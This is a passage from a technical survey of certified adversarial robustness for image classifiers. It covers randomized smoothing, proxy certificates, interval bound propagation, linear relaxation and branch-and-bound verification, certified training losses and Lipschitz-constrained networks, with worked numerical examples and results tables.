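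The damage depends on what happens to refused inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending them to a human reviewer, asking for another proof of identity or stopping the car safely. Each of these fallbacks can cause harm that an attacker might want. An attacker can flood a review team with slightly altered uploads, or stop traffic, without causing a misclassification. The standard threat model counts an attack as successful only if it produces a wrong label, so a system can meet its guarantee while refusing most of its inputs. Deployers who care about availability need to measure the share of inputs with a clean radius of 2ε, or treat a forced abstention as a successful attack.

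### Certified predictions that are wrong

Cullen and colleagues object that a defender can't tell from a certificate whether the input has been attacked. They prove that correct and incorrect predictions can both receive certificates, and that attacked inputs can too.

Mangal and colleagues' theorem that an input which passes the check is not an adversarial example seems to contradict this, but it rests on different assumptions. They assume that the attacker moved the input by no more than the radius checked, in the same norm. They also define "adversarial example" narrowly, as an attacked input whose prediction differs from that of the clean input. Cullen and colleagues allow attacks of any size and ask whether the prediction is correct. They accept that the prediction stays constant if the defender knows the attacker's budget and the certificate covers it.

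Three different situations are compatible with a valid certificate at z:

- Somebody attacked the input but failed to change the prediction. The certificate doesn't reveal the attack, but the attack did no harm.
- The model already misclassified the clean input. The certificate then guarantees that an attack within the budget won't correct the error.
- The attacker exceeded the budget and moved the input deep into the region of another class, where the model is robustly wrong.

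Suppose a traffic-sign classifier predicts "stop" with a certified radius of 0.6. The defender can conclude that the model would also have predicted "stop" on the clean image, provided the attacker changed it by no more than 0.6. This doesn't establish that the sign is a stop sign or that nobody has tampered with the image. Cullen and colleagues are right that a phrase like "guaranteed robust" invites people to assume both, but their objection is to how people read certificates and doesn't affect the theorem.

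A certificate does rule out interference within the budget, so they go too far in arguing that only the absence of a certificate gives a user something reliable to act on. A missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack, since clean inputs near a class boundary also fail the check, but it is a good reason not to trust the prediction.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can guide attackers by revealing where adversarial examples can't be, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This restriction does little against a white-box attacker, who can compute the radii from the weights. It is sensible if the real attackers are outsiders who can only query the system.

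### Proofs that depend on the unseen input

Some methods look certified on a test set but lose their guarantee in deployment, because the proof at x relies on something that changes when the attacker replaces x with z. In randomized smoothing, for example, the L2 radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level, p is the share of noisy copies that vote for the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof assumes that the system uses the same σ throughout the ball. Choosing σ separately for each input to maximize its radius gives larger radii on a test set but breaks this assumption, because the deployed system chooses σ from the attacker's input z, and that σ can differ from the one used in the proof at x.

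For a one-dimensional example of the failure, suppose the base model predicts A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else, and the system chooses between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2.

| Input | With σ = 0.5 | With σ = 2 | The system answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | A, radius 0.85 | B, radius 0.60 | A |
| z = 0.4 | A, radius 0.59 | B, radius 0.63 | B |

The two inputs are 0.4 apart and both pass a check at ε = 0.5, but they get different predictions. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can therefore change the prediction, and the new prediction will also be certified. Each radius in the table is correct for a classifier that always uses that σ, but neither proof applies to the deployed system because it switches between the two classifiers.

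A sound version must either use one noise level everywhere or prove how far σ can vary within the ball and allow for the worst value. Another approach is to store past answers and shrink any new certificate that would contradict them. The answer to an input then depends on which nearby inputs were submitted earlier, and the attacker may have submitted them.

Zhang and colleagues' detectors for ordinary pre-trained networks have a milder form of the problem. When a network has a known Lipschitz constant, their rule provably rejects every successful attack within the budget. Ordinary networks have no useful constant, so the detectors estimate a local one from z and another input that the defender makes by attacking z. On CIFAR-10, with the standard VGG16 network, the detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the budget, and between 62% and 82% of these rejections counted as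 formally certified.

A rejection counts as certified if the local estimate reaches a threshold that depends on the clean input's margin and its distance from another point. An evaluator who made the attack knows both values, but a deployed defender doesn't, so the certified share describes a test set and can't tell the defender whether a particular rejection is certified. The detectors can also reject many clean images. At an L2 budget of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of clean inputs to this network, and 32.2% after adversarial training.

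### Defences that adapt to each input

The defender could use extra computation on the received input z. Adaptive test-time defences do this by solving an optimisation problem for every input. Some "purify" the input, altering it before classification to remove a possible perturbation, while others adjust the model's parameters or internal activations. Neither approach gives the defender new information about x. Purification followed by classification is still a procedure that turns z into a prediction, and an attacker who knows the procedure can search for a z that makes the whole procedure give a wrong prediction.

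Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine such defences on CIFAR-10, eight of them with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They compared each defence with the fixed model it was built on. A selection:

| Defence | Running time, relative to the fixed model | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack | Fixed model alone |
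|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification by a hand-designed objective | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Purification with added random noise | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Purification using a collection of other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Purification by an energy-based generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Purification by a self-supervised objective | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
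| Extra layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

All nine papers overestimated the robustness of their defences. Four defences made an already robust model weaker, and the others improved robustness slightly or started from a model with almost none. The best of these raised an undefended model's robustness from 0% to 33.7%, which adversarial training alone easily exceeds.

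The evaluation of the differential-equation layer was flawed. Its designers made adversarial examples for the fixed model and tested the defence on them, but their attack software returned the original image whenever the attack failed. Because the fixed model was robust, most of the "attacked" images were clean. This procedure gave a robust accuracy of 60.9% on 1,000 images, which fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues made sure that every image was perturbed.

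Running extra computation on z can work if it tests whether the predicted class changes nearby. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an attack on each received input and flags the input if the attack succeeds within ε. If z is an adversarial example made from x, then x is a nearby input with a different prediction, so an exact attack on z will succeed and z will be flagged. This is the same symmetry argument as before, with an exact search as the certifier.

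Searching exactly for a change of class within ε of the received input is NP-hard in the worst case, but evading this search is harder still. An attacker with a larger budget needs a misclassified input with no change of class within ε. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding one belongs to a class of problems believed to stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step. Ordinarily the defender is at a disadvantage, because training a network to be robust at even one input is in this harder class, while attacking it is only NP-complete. These are worst-case results and don't show that typical networks are hard to fool.

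An exact search is slow even for tiny models, so Marro and Lombardi also tested seven fast attacks on networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The nearest adversarial example that these attacks found was on average 4.1% further away than the true nearest one on MNIST, and 2.2% further on CIFAR-10. A check based on fast attacks would therefore miss few cases on ordinary test images. But it would not be a certificate, because averages over test images don't cover inputs designed to make the fast attacks fail.

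### Cheaper checks calibrated on clean inputs

Checking an input with randomized smoothing typically takes about 2,000 runs of the model. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a proxy certificate whose check needs only one. It adds noise to z once and approves the prediction if the model's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold λ. In exchange, the guarantee holds only on average across future inputs. The proxy should approve a prediction that an attack has changed in at most a share α of cases, which they set at 5%.

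The developers choose λ before deployment, using between 200 and 500 clean inputs without labels:

1. They run the expensive certificate once on each calibration input.
2. They set aside the inputs that pass. No attack within the budget can change the prediction there, so a wrong approval is impossible.
3. They add noise to each of the other inputs and record whether the proxy would approve it at a given λ.
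4. They pick the smallest λ for which (1 + k)/(n + 1) ≤ α′, where k is the number of these approvals, n is the number of calibration inputs and α′ is a stricter target than α.

Calibration on clean data would not normally give a guarantee for attacked inputs. The proof provides one by splitting a wrong approval into two conditions. An attack must be able to change the prediction, and the proxy must approve the received input z. Whether an attack can change the prediction depends only on the clean input x, which comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. The added noise limits how much the probability of approval can differ between x and z, and the target α′ allows for that difference.

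At the noise level in the experiments, σ = 0.5, the formula gives an α′ of 2.7% for an L2 radius of 0.14, 1.6% for 0.25, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. With 500 calibration inputs and no approvals, (1 + k)/(n + 1) is 0.2%, which is above 0.08%, so the basic method can't reach a radius of 0.75. A variant that draws up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input can reach it. With a vision transformer, a larger kind of image model, the variant certified 38.9% of images at that radius, compared with 59.8% for full smoothing.

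The results of the basic method on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 were:

| L2 radius | Smoothing: certified / certified and correct | Proxy: approved / approved and correct | Measured rate of wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% / 56.1% | 56.1% / 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% / 53.6% | 46.3% / 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% / 47.6% | 29.0% / 28.0% | 0.3% |

The check takes a single run, but choosing the label still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 runs instead of 2,000. The defender can also use the proxy as a filter and run the full certificate only when the proxy rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, this accepted 72.4% of images with an average of 829 runs each. The best deterministic certificate that Zargarbashi and colleagues cite, from a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound, reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at this radius. The proxy's 48.5% is higher,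 but its guarantee holds only on average, while the deterministic certificate holds for every input it covers.

The proxy falls further short of the full certificate on text. With a news-topic classifier and an attacker who inserts words, the proxy approved 70.7% of articles for one insertion, while the full certificate approved 89.3%. For three insertions, the figures were 23.9% and 61.8%.

An average guarantee permits failures that a standard certificate rules out. The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, approved or not. If the proxy approves 29% of inputs, one approval in six could be wrong without exceeding the limit, although the measured rates were far lower. The error can exceed 5% for rare classes or for an unlucky set of calibration inputs. It reached 5.8% in one test with the vision transformer.

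The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't control which clean inputs arrive. That is reasonable for a camera on a public road, but on an upload platform the attacker supplies both the clean image and the perturbation, and can keep submitting the kind of image on which the proxy makes most of its mistakes. A standard certificate doesn't need this assumption, because its guarantee holds for each input separately.

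## L-infinity certificates from bound propagation and exact verification

An L-infinity ball is a box, with a separate interval for each entry of the input. Interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, can therefore represent the full set of allowed inputs exactly. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes this box through the network and computes, at each layer, a new box that contains every value the neurons can take. If the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in the final box, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

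### Passing a box through the network

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rule for each kind of layer. A linear layer computes Wz + b from its input z. Let μ be the centre of the incoming box and r its radius, which is half the width of each interval. The outgoing box has

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

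where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. They appear because the extreme value of an output neuron occurs when every input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes that neuron furthest, so the effects add up and never cancel.

A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. It never decreases as its input grows, so the certifier only has to apply it to the two ends of the interval, and the interval from l to u becomes the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

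Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which predicts the positive class when f is above 0. At x = (1, 0.3) the output is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. With a budget of ε = 0.2, IBP proceeds as follows:

1. The inputs range from 0.8 to 1.2 for x₁ and from 0.1 to 0.5 for x₂.
2. The linear layer gives a centre of (1.3, 0.7) and a radius of 0.4 for both neurons. So x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.7, and x₁ − x₂ between 0.3 and 1.1.
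3. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
4. The output lies between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The lower bound of −0.2 is negative, so IBP cannot certify robustness here. However, no input produces −0.2, because the first neuron reaches 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.8 and the second reaches 1.1 only when x₁ is 1.2. Each interval is exact for its own neuron, but the combined bound is loose because IBP treats the neurons as independent when both depend on x₁.

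A certifier that keeps the formulas can complete the proof. Both ReLUs are active throughout the box, so f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. This ranges from 0.2 to 1.0, so the prediction is robust. At this input, IBP can certify any budget below 0.15, while the true limit is 0.3.

Gowal and colleagues remove one instance of this error with little extra computation. Suppose the last layer computes a score of 3h for the correct class and 2h for a rival, where h lies between 1 and 2. Bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of 3 − 4 = −1 on their difference. Subtracting the weights first gives a difference of h, which is at least 1. IBP can always merge the last linear layer with the comparison in this way, but the errors from earlier layers remain.

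Those errors can grow quickly with depth. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) found that most linear layers multiplied the box's radius by 10 to 100. ReLU layers shrink the box again, to about half its size if it is very large and to less than half if it is small and most neurons are inactive. Even so, the final box on an ordinarily trained network is usually far too wide to prove anything.

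### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation does in general what the substitution above did in one case. For every neuron, the certifier stores two linear functions of the previous layer, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that is never below it. To find a lower bound on the output, it works backwards from the last layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower function and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper function, until only the inputs remain. The result has the form p·x′ + q, which is a valid lower bound at every allowed input x′. Its minimum over the L-infinity ball around x is

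p·x + q − ε‖p‖₁,

with ‖p‖₂ in place of ‖p‖₁ for an L2 ball.

Linear layers cause no error in this procedure, and neither do stable ReLUs, which stay active or inactive throughout the ball. An unstable ReLU is one whose input z can be negative or positive. If z ranges from l to u, the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU is

u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the lower function, any line s·z with a slope s between 0 and 1 is valid. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual choices. Wong and Kolter's 2018 method gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN, also from 2018, uses a slope of 0 if the interval extends at least as far below zero as above it, and a slope of 1 otherwise. This rule leaves less space between the two lines.

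Wong and Kolter derived their bound from linear programming. Finding the lowest output that the linear constraints allow is a linear program, and any feasible solution to its dual gives a lower bound on that output. A certifier can therefore use a fixed formula to pick a reasonable feasible dual solution, without solving the program, and the certificate is still sound.

To see an unstable ReLU at work, move the example to x = (0.4, 0.3), again with ε = 0.2. Now x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.3 and 1.1, but x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.5. Intervals give a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The upper line for the second ReLU is 0.625(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3), so

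f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.625(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3) = 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ − 0.1875.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.05. This is below the true minimum of 0.2 but still positive, so the proof succeeds.

The extra precision of linear relaxation takes more time. Li and colleagues give a running time proportional to the square of the layer width for intervals and to its cube for linear relaxation. On a layer with 1,000 neurons, that can make linear relaxation about a thousand times slower.

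### Splitting the problem into cases

With a budget of 0.25, the same relaxation fails to certify the point (0.4, 0.3). The interval for x₁ − x₂ widens to [−0.4, 0.6], and the lower bound on f drops to −0.10. Choosing a different line can't help, because the upper line is already as low as a straight line can be.

Branch and bound avoids this problem by splitting on the unstable ReLU. If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the ReLU is active and f = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, the ReLU outputs 0 and f = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.2. The two cases cover every allowed input, and f is positive in both, so the prediction is robust.

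In a larger network, each case may contain further unstable ReLUs. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) describe the general loop in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. The verifier computes a lower bound for each open case with an incomplete method and closes the case if the bound is positive. It also runs attacks, and a successful attack disproves robustness by providing a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits the remaining cases and repeats. Once it has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear in each case and linear programming gives the exact answer.

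α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers, improves the bounds inside this loop. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier tunes by gradient ascent instead of fixing them in advance. The β stands for multipliers that bring the splitting conditions into the bound. In the inactive case above, the bound of 0.2 comes from setting x₁ = 0.15 and x₂ = 0.05, which violates the condition x₁ ≤ x₂. Adding the multiple 1·(x₁ − x₂), which is never positive in this case, turns x₁ + x₂ into 2x₁ and raises the bound to 0.3. These calculations run well on graphics processors, so the verifier can process many cases at once.

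An older approach gives the problem to a mixed-integer solver, with a binary variable for each unstable ReLU. Gowal and colleagues used such a solver with a limit of ten minutes per image. They also show why a complete method is useful even for a small network. For a handwritten eight and a perturbation budget of 0.1, an attack with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to change the label, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation that made the network classify the image as a two.

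### How hard exact verification is

A network with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ cases to check. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no method can run in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is the hard part, because checking a proposed one takes only one run of the network.

A small construction shows why. It starts from a logical formula with m clauses, each of the form "A or B or not C". Deciding whether some assignment makes all the clauses true is a standard NP-complete problem. The network represents each variable by an input x between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not" by 1 − x. If s is the sum of a clause's three values, then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) equals min(1, s), which is 1 when the clause is true. Similarly, x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals min(x, 1 − x), which is 0 only if x is exactly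 0 or 1. The network's output is the sum of min(1, s) over all clauses, minus m times the sum of min(x, 1 − x) over all variables. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the output reaches m. Otherwise it never exceeds m − 1. The inputs form an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every entry is 0.5. A fast exact verifier could determine whether the output stays below m − 0.5 on this ball, and so solve the logical problem.

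Approximating the radius is also hard in general. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius for every network.

These results describe the worst case over possible networks. In practice, running time depends mostly on how many ReLUs are unstable and how loose the bounds are, and training can change both. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on networks trained for certification, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Verifying one group of CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change which configurations performed best.

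### What tighter relaxations can and cannot achieve

Multi-neuron relaxations, which constrain several ReLUs jointly, fall between fast linear bounds and full case-splitting. In the example with a budget of 0.25, a joint relaxation can succeed without splitting by replacing the set of reachable hidden values with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The bound is exact because a linear output has the same minimum over a set as over its hull.

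*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds for ReLU networks in general, even if they compute the convex hull of all the neurons in each layer. Inexactness can arise from the second ReLU layer onward. The hull contains combinations of hidden values that no input produces, and later layers may map these to outputs that appear unsafe. The proof also covers relaxations that span a finite number of layers at once and networks with smooth activations such as the logistic sigmoid. The paper calls this result a "universal convex barrier".

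The same work also proves a more encouraging result, that a network can be rewritten as one that computes the same function and for which a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact. Relaxations that treat each neuron separately can't achieve this for every network. So whether a convex proof exists depends on both the function and how the network represents it. The theorem shows that a suitable rewriting exists, but not that it can be found efficiently, and multi-neuron relaxations already take a lot of computation.

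### Training a network to suit the certifier

Developers can instead train the network so that cheap bounds are enough. Certified training takes the bounds that IBP computes for a training image and builds the worst combination they allow: the lowest score for the correct class y and the highest score for every other class. Xu and Singh write the resulting cross-entropy loss as

ln(1 + Σ exp(ōᵢ − o̲ᵧ)),

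where ōᵢ is the upper bound for class i, o̲ᵧ is the lower bound for the correct class and the sum covers all the other classes. The value is never below the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training uses a value that is never above it. Lowering it pushes the network to keep its boxes narrow and its margins wide.

This loss makes training unstable if it is applied from the start, because the boxes of an untrained network are very large. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with a budget of 0 and raised it slowly to the target. They also mixed in the ordinary loss, whose weight fell from 1 to 0.5 during training. For their small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and 2 minutes for Wong and Kolter's method.

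Training a network with IBP at a large perturbation budget makes its interval bounds nearly exact, although such bounds are useless on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, IBP alone failed to certify 68.4% of test images, counting misclassified ones, and a mixed-integer solver failed on 68.0%. At 2/255, the gap was larger, with 55.9% for IBP and 50.0% for the solver.

Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) lowers accuracy on clean images. Keeping the final box narrow limits the total size of the network's weights and prevents it from using fine detail that would help it classify. Müller and colleagues separate the worst-case margin into two parts, the margin at the centre of the box and the radius that IBP adds to it. Training has to shrink the radius even where it consists mostly of approximation error, so the looseness of the bound regularises the network more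 than necessary.

### Why looser bounds often train better networks

Training with tighter bounds usually makes the result worse in practice, even though tighter bounds should reduce this drawback. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound at a budget of 0.3, then certified each trained version with the bound used to train it. They measured each bound's tightness by how much it could certify on an ordinarily trained network over a range of budgets.

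| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Loss changes continuously | Low sensitivity to weights | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN for the output, IBP for inner layers | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's lines | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

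Every bound from hBox is at least as tight as the one from IBP, so hBox certifies every network that IBP certifies. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox could therefore never do worse than training with IBP. The worse result in the hBox row must come from the optimiser failing to find good weights, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes.

Some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Take a single neuron ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a weight. If w is at or just below 0, CROWN picks the lower line with slope 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. If w is just above 0, CROWN picks the line with slope 1, and the bound becomes w, which is close to 0. Gradient descent uses only the local gradient, which does not reflect this drop. A large network has many such neurons, and each can cause a jump.

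The other cause is sensitivity. Both the numerator and the denominator of the slope u/(u − l) depend on the weights. Substituting these slopes through many layers gives a loss that can be a ratio of polynomials of very high degree, and such a loss can have many poor local optima in which training gets stuck. For a network with three linear layers, two ReLU layers and 100 neurons per layer, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues allows a degree of up to 60,000 with Wong and Kolter's lines. With IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear in the weights of the first layer.

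The table alone is weak evidence because the five relaxations differ in more than two ways. Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps more directly by deliberately loosening IBP and adding artificial jumps while keeping tightness roughly comparable. At one level of looseness, certified accuracy fell from 78.3% with few jumps to 11.3% with very frequent ones. At very low looseness, where the jumps were also tiny, they made almost no difference. The researchers also altered the relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but each change tended to worsen another property, and none of the altered versions beat IBP.

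The pattern has exceptions. On a small FashionMNIST network, the mixture of CROWN and IBP reached 41.1%, compared with 40.4% for IBP alone. CROWN-IBP, which starts training with the tighter mixture and gradually moves to IBP, often does better than training with IBP throughout.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

The most successful recent methods still use IBP's simple arithmetic but rely on it less. Their training losses lie between the adversarial training loss, which leaves networks hard to verify, and the IBP loss, which reduces accuracy.

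SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, passes a smaller box through the network:

1. An attack searches the full ball of radius ε for the input with the highest loss.
2. The method chooses a smaller radius τ, and moves the attack point towards the clean input just far enough for a box of radius τ around it to fit inside the full ball.
3. IBP computes the worst-case loss over this small box.

Shrinking the box reduces the approximation error more than proportionally. In trained networks most ReLUs are inactive, and a small box tends to stay on the inactive side, where its width drops to zero, while a large box extends into the active side.

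De Palma and colleagues showed that a weighted average works as well. Their MTL-IBP adds two losses,

(1 − α)·(loss at the attack point) + α·(IBP loss),

with α between 0 and 1. A variant, CC-IBP, averages the score differences first and then computes the loss. The effect is easy to compute for the two-neuron network at x = (1, 0.3) with ε = 0.2, treating f as the margin of the correct class, so that the loss is ln(1 + e^(−f)):

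| Training loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| Adversarial training | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| SABR with τ = 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.693 |
| CC-IBP with α = 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.693 |
| MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 | average of two losses | 0.698 |
| IBP | −0.2 | 0.798 |

The attack finds the exact minimum here, so the true worst-case loss is 0.598, which IBP overstates by a third. On a real network, the attack may miss the minimum, and the exact value is unknown.

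Like the multi-norm training loss of Jiang and colleagues, these mixed losses are not sound upper bounds, so developers verify the finished network separately, usually with branch and bound. The best α also depends on the verifier. A strong verifier can handle a network with some unstable ReLUs, so training can use a smaller α than a weak verifier would need and keep more accuracy.

De Palma and colleagues found that choosing α to bring the loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily give a better network. They think the important property is expressivity, which means that one parameter can move the loss continuously from the adversarial value to the IBP value. SABR also has this property, with the size of the small box as the parameter. This fits the earlier evidence on tightness. Training has to produce a network that the verifier can handle, and accurately estimating the current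 network's worst case is not always the best way to do that.

### Methods from 2026

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a second source of guidance, an adversarially trained teacher network. Such a network usually classifies better than a certified one but is hard to verify. The paper's method, CC-Dist, trains a certifiable student with the same architecture to imitate the teacher's features, which are the activations just before the last linear layer.

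CC-Dist penalises the largest possible distance between the student's features under attack and the teacher's clean features, because matching features on clean images alone would not control what happens under attack. IBP gives an interval for each student feature, and the end further from the teacher's value gives an upper bound on this distance. The method blends these interval ends with the features at an attack point, using the same α as the CC-IBP loss. The students had a better trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness than earlier methods, and far more certified robustness than their teachers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also trains certified models by distillation, and notes that IBP is at the core of all the recent leading methods.

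Kaulen and colleagues' results give reason for caution about how much of the progress comes from new losses. They tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the same automated search. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newer SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly best, though CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6% in clean accuracy over its best published result. At 8/255, the four methods performed about equally well, and plain IBP was among the best choices when clean accuracy mattered most. Part of the reason is that later work had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one that Gowal and colleagues used in 2018, and this shift turned out to matter.

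At larger perturbation budgets, eight years of work on losses and relaxations have improved little on interval bound propagation. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that developers aim for networks that fast methods can verify, instead of giving verifiers more time to prove a few extra images robust.

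## Certificates from networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Bound propagation has to pass a new box through the network for every input it certifies. A Lipschitz constant is a property of the whole network, so a developer can compute it once and reuse it for every input. Certifying an input then requires only the margin, which the network already produces when it makes a prediction.

### From a margin to a radius

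Suppose that the vector of class scores, F(x), changes by at most L per unit of L2 distance. A perturbation δ then moves this vector by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. To close the gap between the predicted class and a rival, the most efficient movement lowers one score and raises the other equally. Each score changes by L‖δ‖/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2·L·‖δ‖. With a margin of q(x), this gives the radius used earlier to check received inputs. The prediction can't change as long as

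‖δ‖ < q(x)/(√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this result along with a sharper version for networks that end in a linear layer. The sharper version multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the network before that layer by ‖w_c − w_j‖, the distance between the weight vectors of the predicted class c and a rival j. This gives a larger radius when the two classes have similar weights.

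A binary classifier can use a single score f and predict the class from its sign. An attack then has to change only one score, so the radius is |f(x)|/L, without the factor √2.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of interval bounds, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how this works. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector. The first layer stretches every vector by exactly √2, and the output layer, with weights 1 and −1, also has a spectral norm of √2. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so L is at most √2·√2 = 2. At x = (1, 0.3) the score is 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3. This is also the true distance to the boundary, which the attacker reaches by lowering x₂ to 0.

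The same certificate is looser at x = (0.1, 0.5). The score is again 0.6 and the certified radius again 0.3, but the second ReLU is inactive here, so f equals x₁ + x₂ and changes by at most √2 per unit of distance. The nearest point where the score reaches 0 is 0.42 away. A global constant must cover the steepest part of the function, even if the function is flatter near x.

### Why multiplying layer bounds usually fails

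Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid bound, but the bound is exact only if each layer's most-stretched direction is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their spectral norms is 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of about a million for a network whose true constant is still 1.

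Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the sources of looseness in the bound for a small, ordinarily trained network. The product bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find at any input. Using a global constant instead of a local one loosened the bound by only a further factor of about 1.1. Most of the looseness therefore seems to come from multiplying the layers' constants, although the factor of 40 may be too high because the search could have missed larger gradients.

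Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review several better estimates of the Lipschitz constant, including SeqLip, which accounts for how neighbouring layers align, and LipSDP, which solves a large convex optimisation problem. LipMIP uses mixed-integer programming to find the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region, but only for small networks.

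Even an exact Lipschitz constant would give only a small certified radius if the network's output changes quickly with its input. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around a CIFAR-10 image, and it falls from 10.2 to 0 within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Developers who want useful certificates therefore design the network to keep its Lipschitz bound small.

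### Layers that preserve length

The usual design gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but it shrinks vectors in every direction except the one the matrix stretches most. After many layers, most differences between inputs have become small, which makes the margins small too. An orthogonal matrix, for which WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector, so the product bound is exact for a stack of orthogonal layers.

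The activation function matters for the same reason. A ReLU discards all differences between negative values. Many Lipschitz networks instead use GroupSort, which sorts the activations within small groups. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it discards much less. Brau and colleagues note that ReLU networks with constrained norms cannot represent even the absolute value function while preserving gradient length. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, removes this limitation for networks with a single output.

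The oldest way to obtain nearly orthogonal weights is to add a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks, from 2017, use a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Because training must also reduce the classification loss, the weights end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so, and a certificate must use the layers' actual norms.

Parameterization builds the constraint into the layer. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into a layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the table, I is the identity matrix, A is θ − θᵀ, and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of the absolute values in θᵀθ.

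| Layer | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal |
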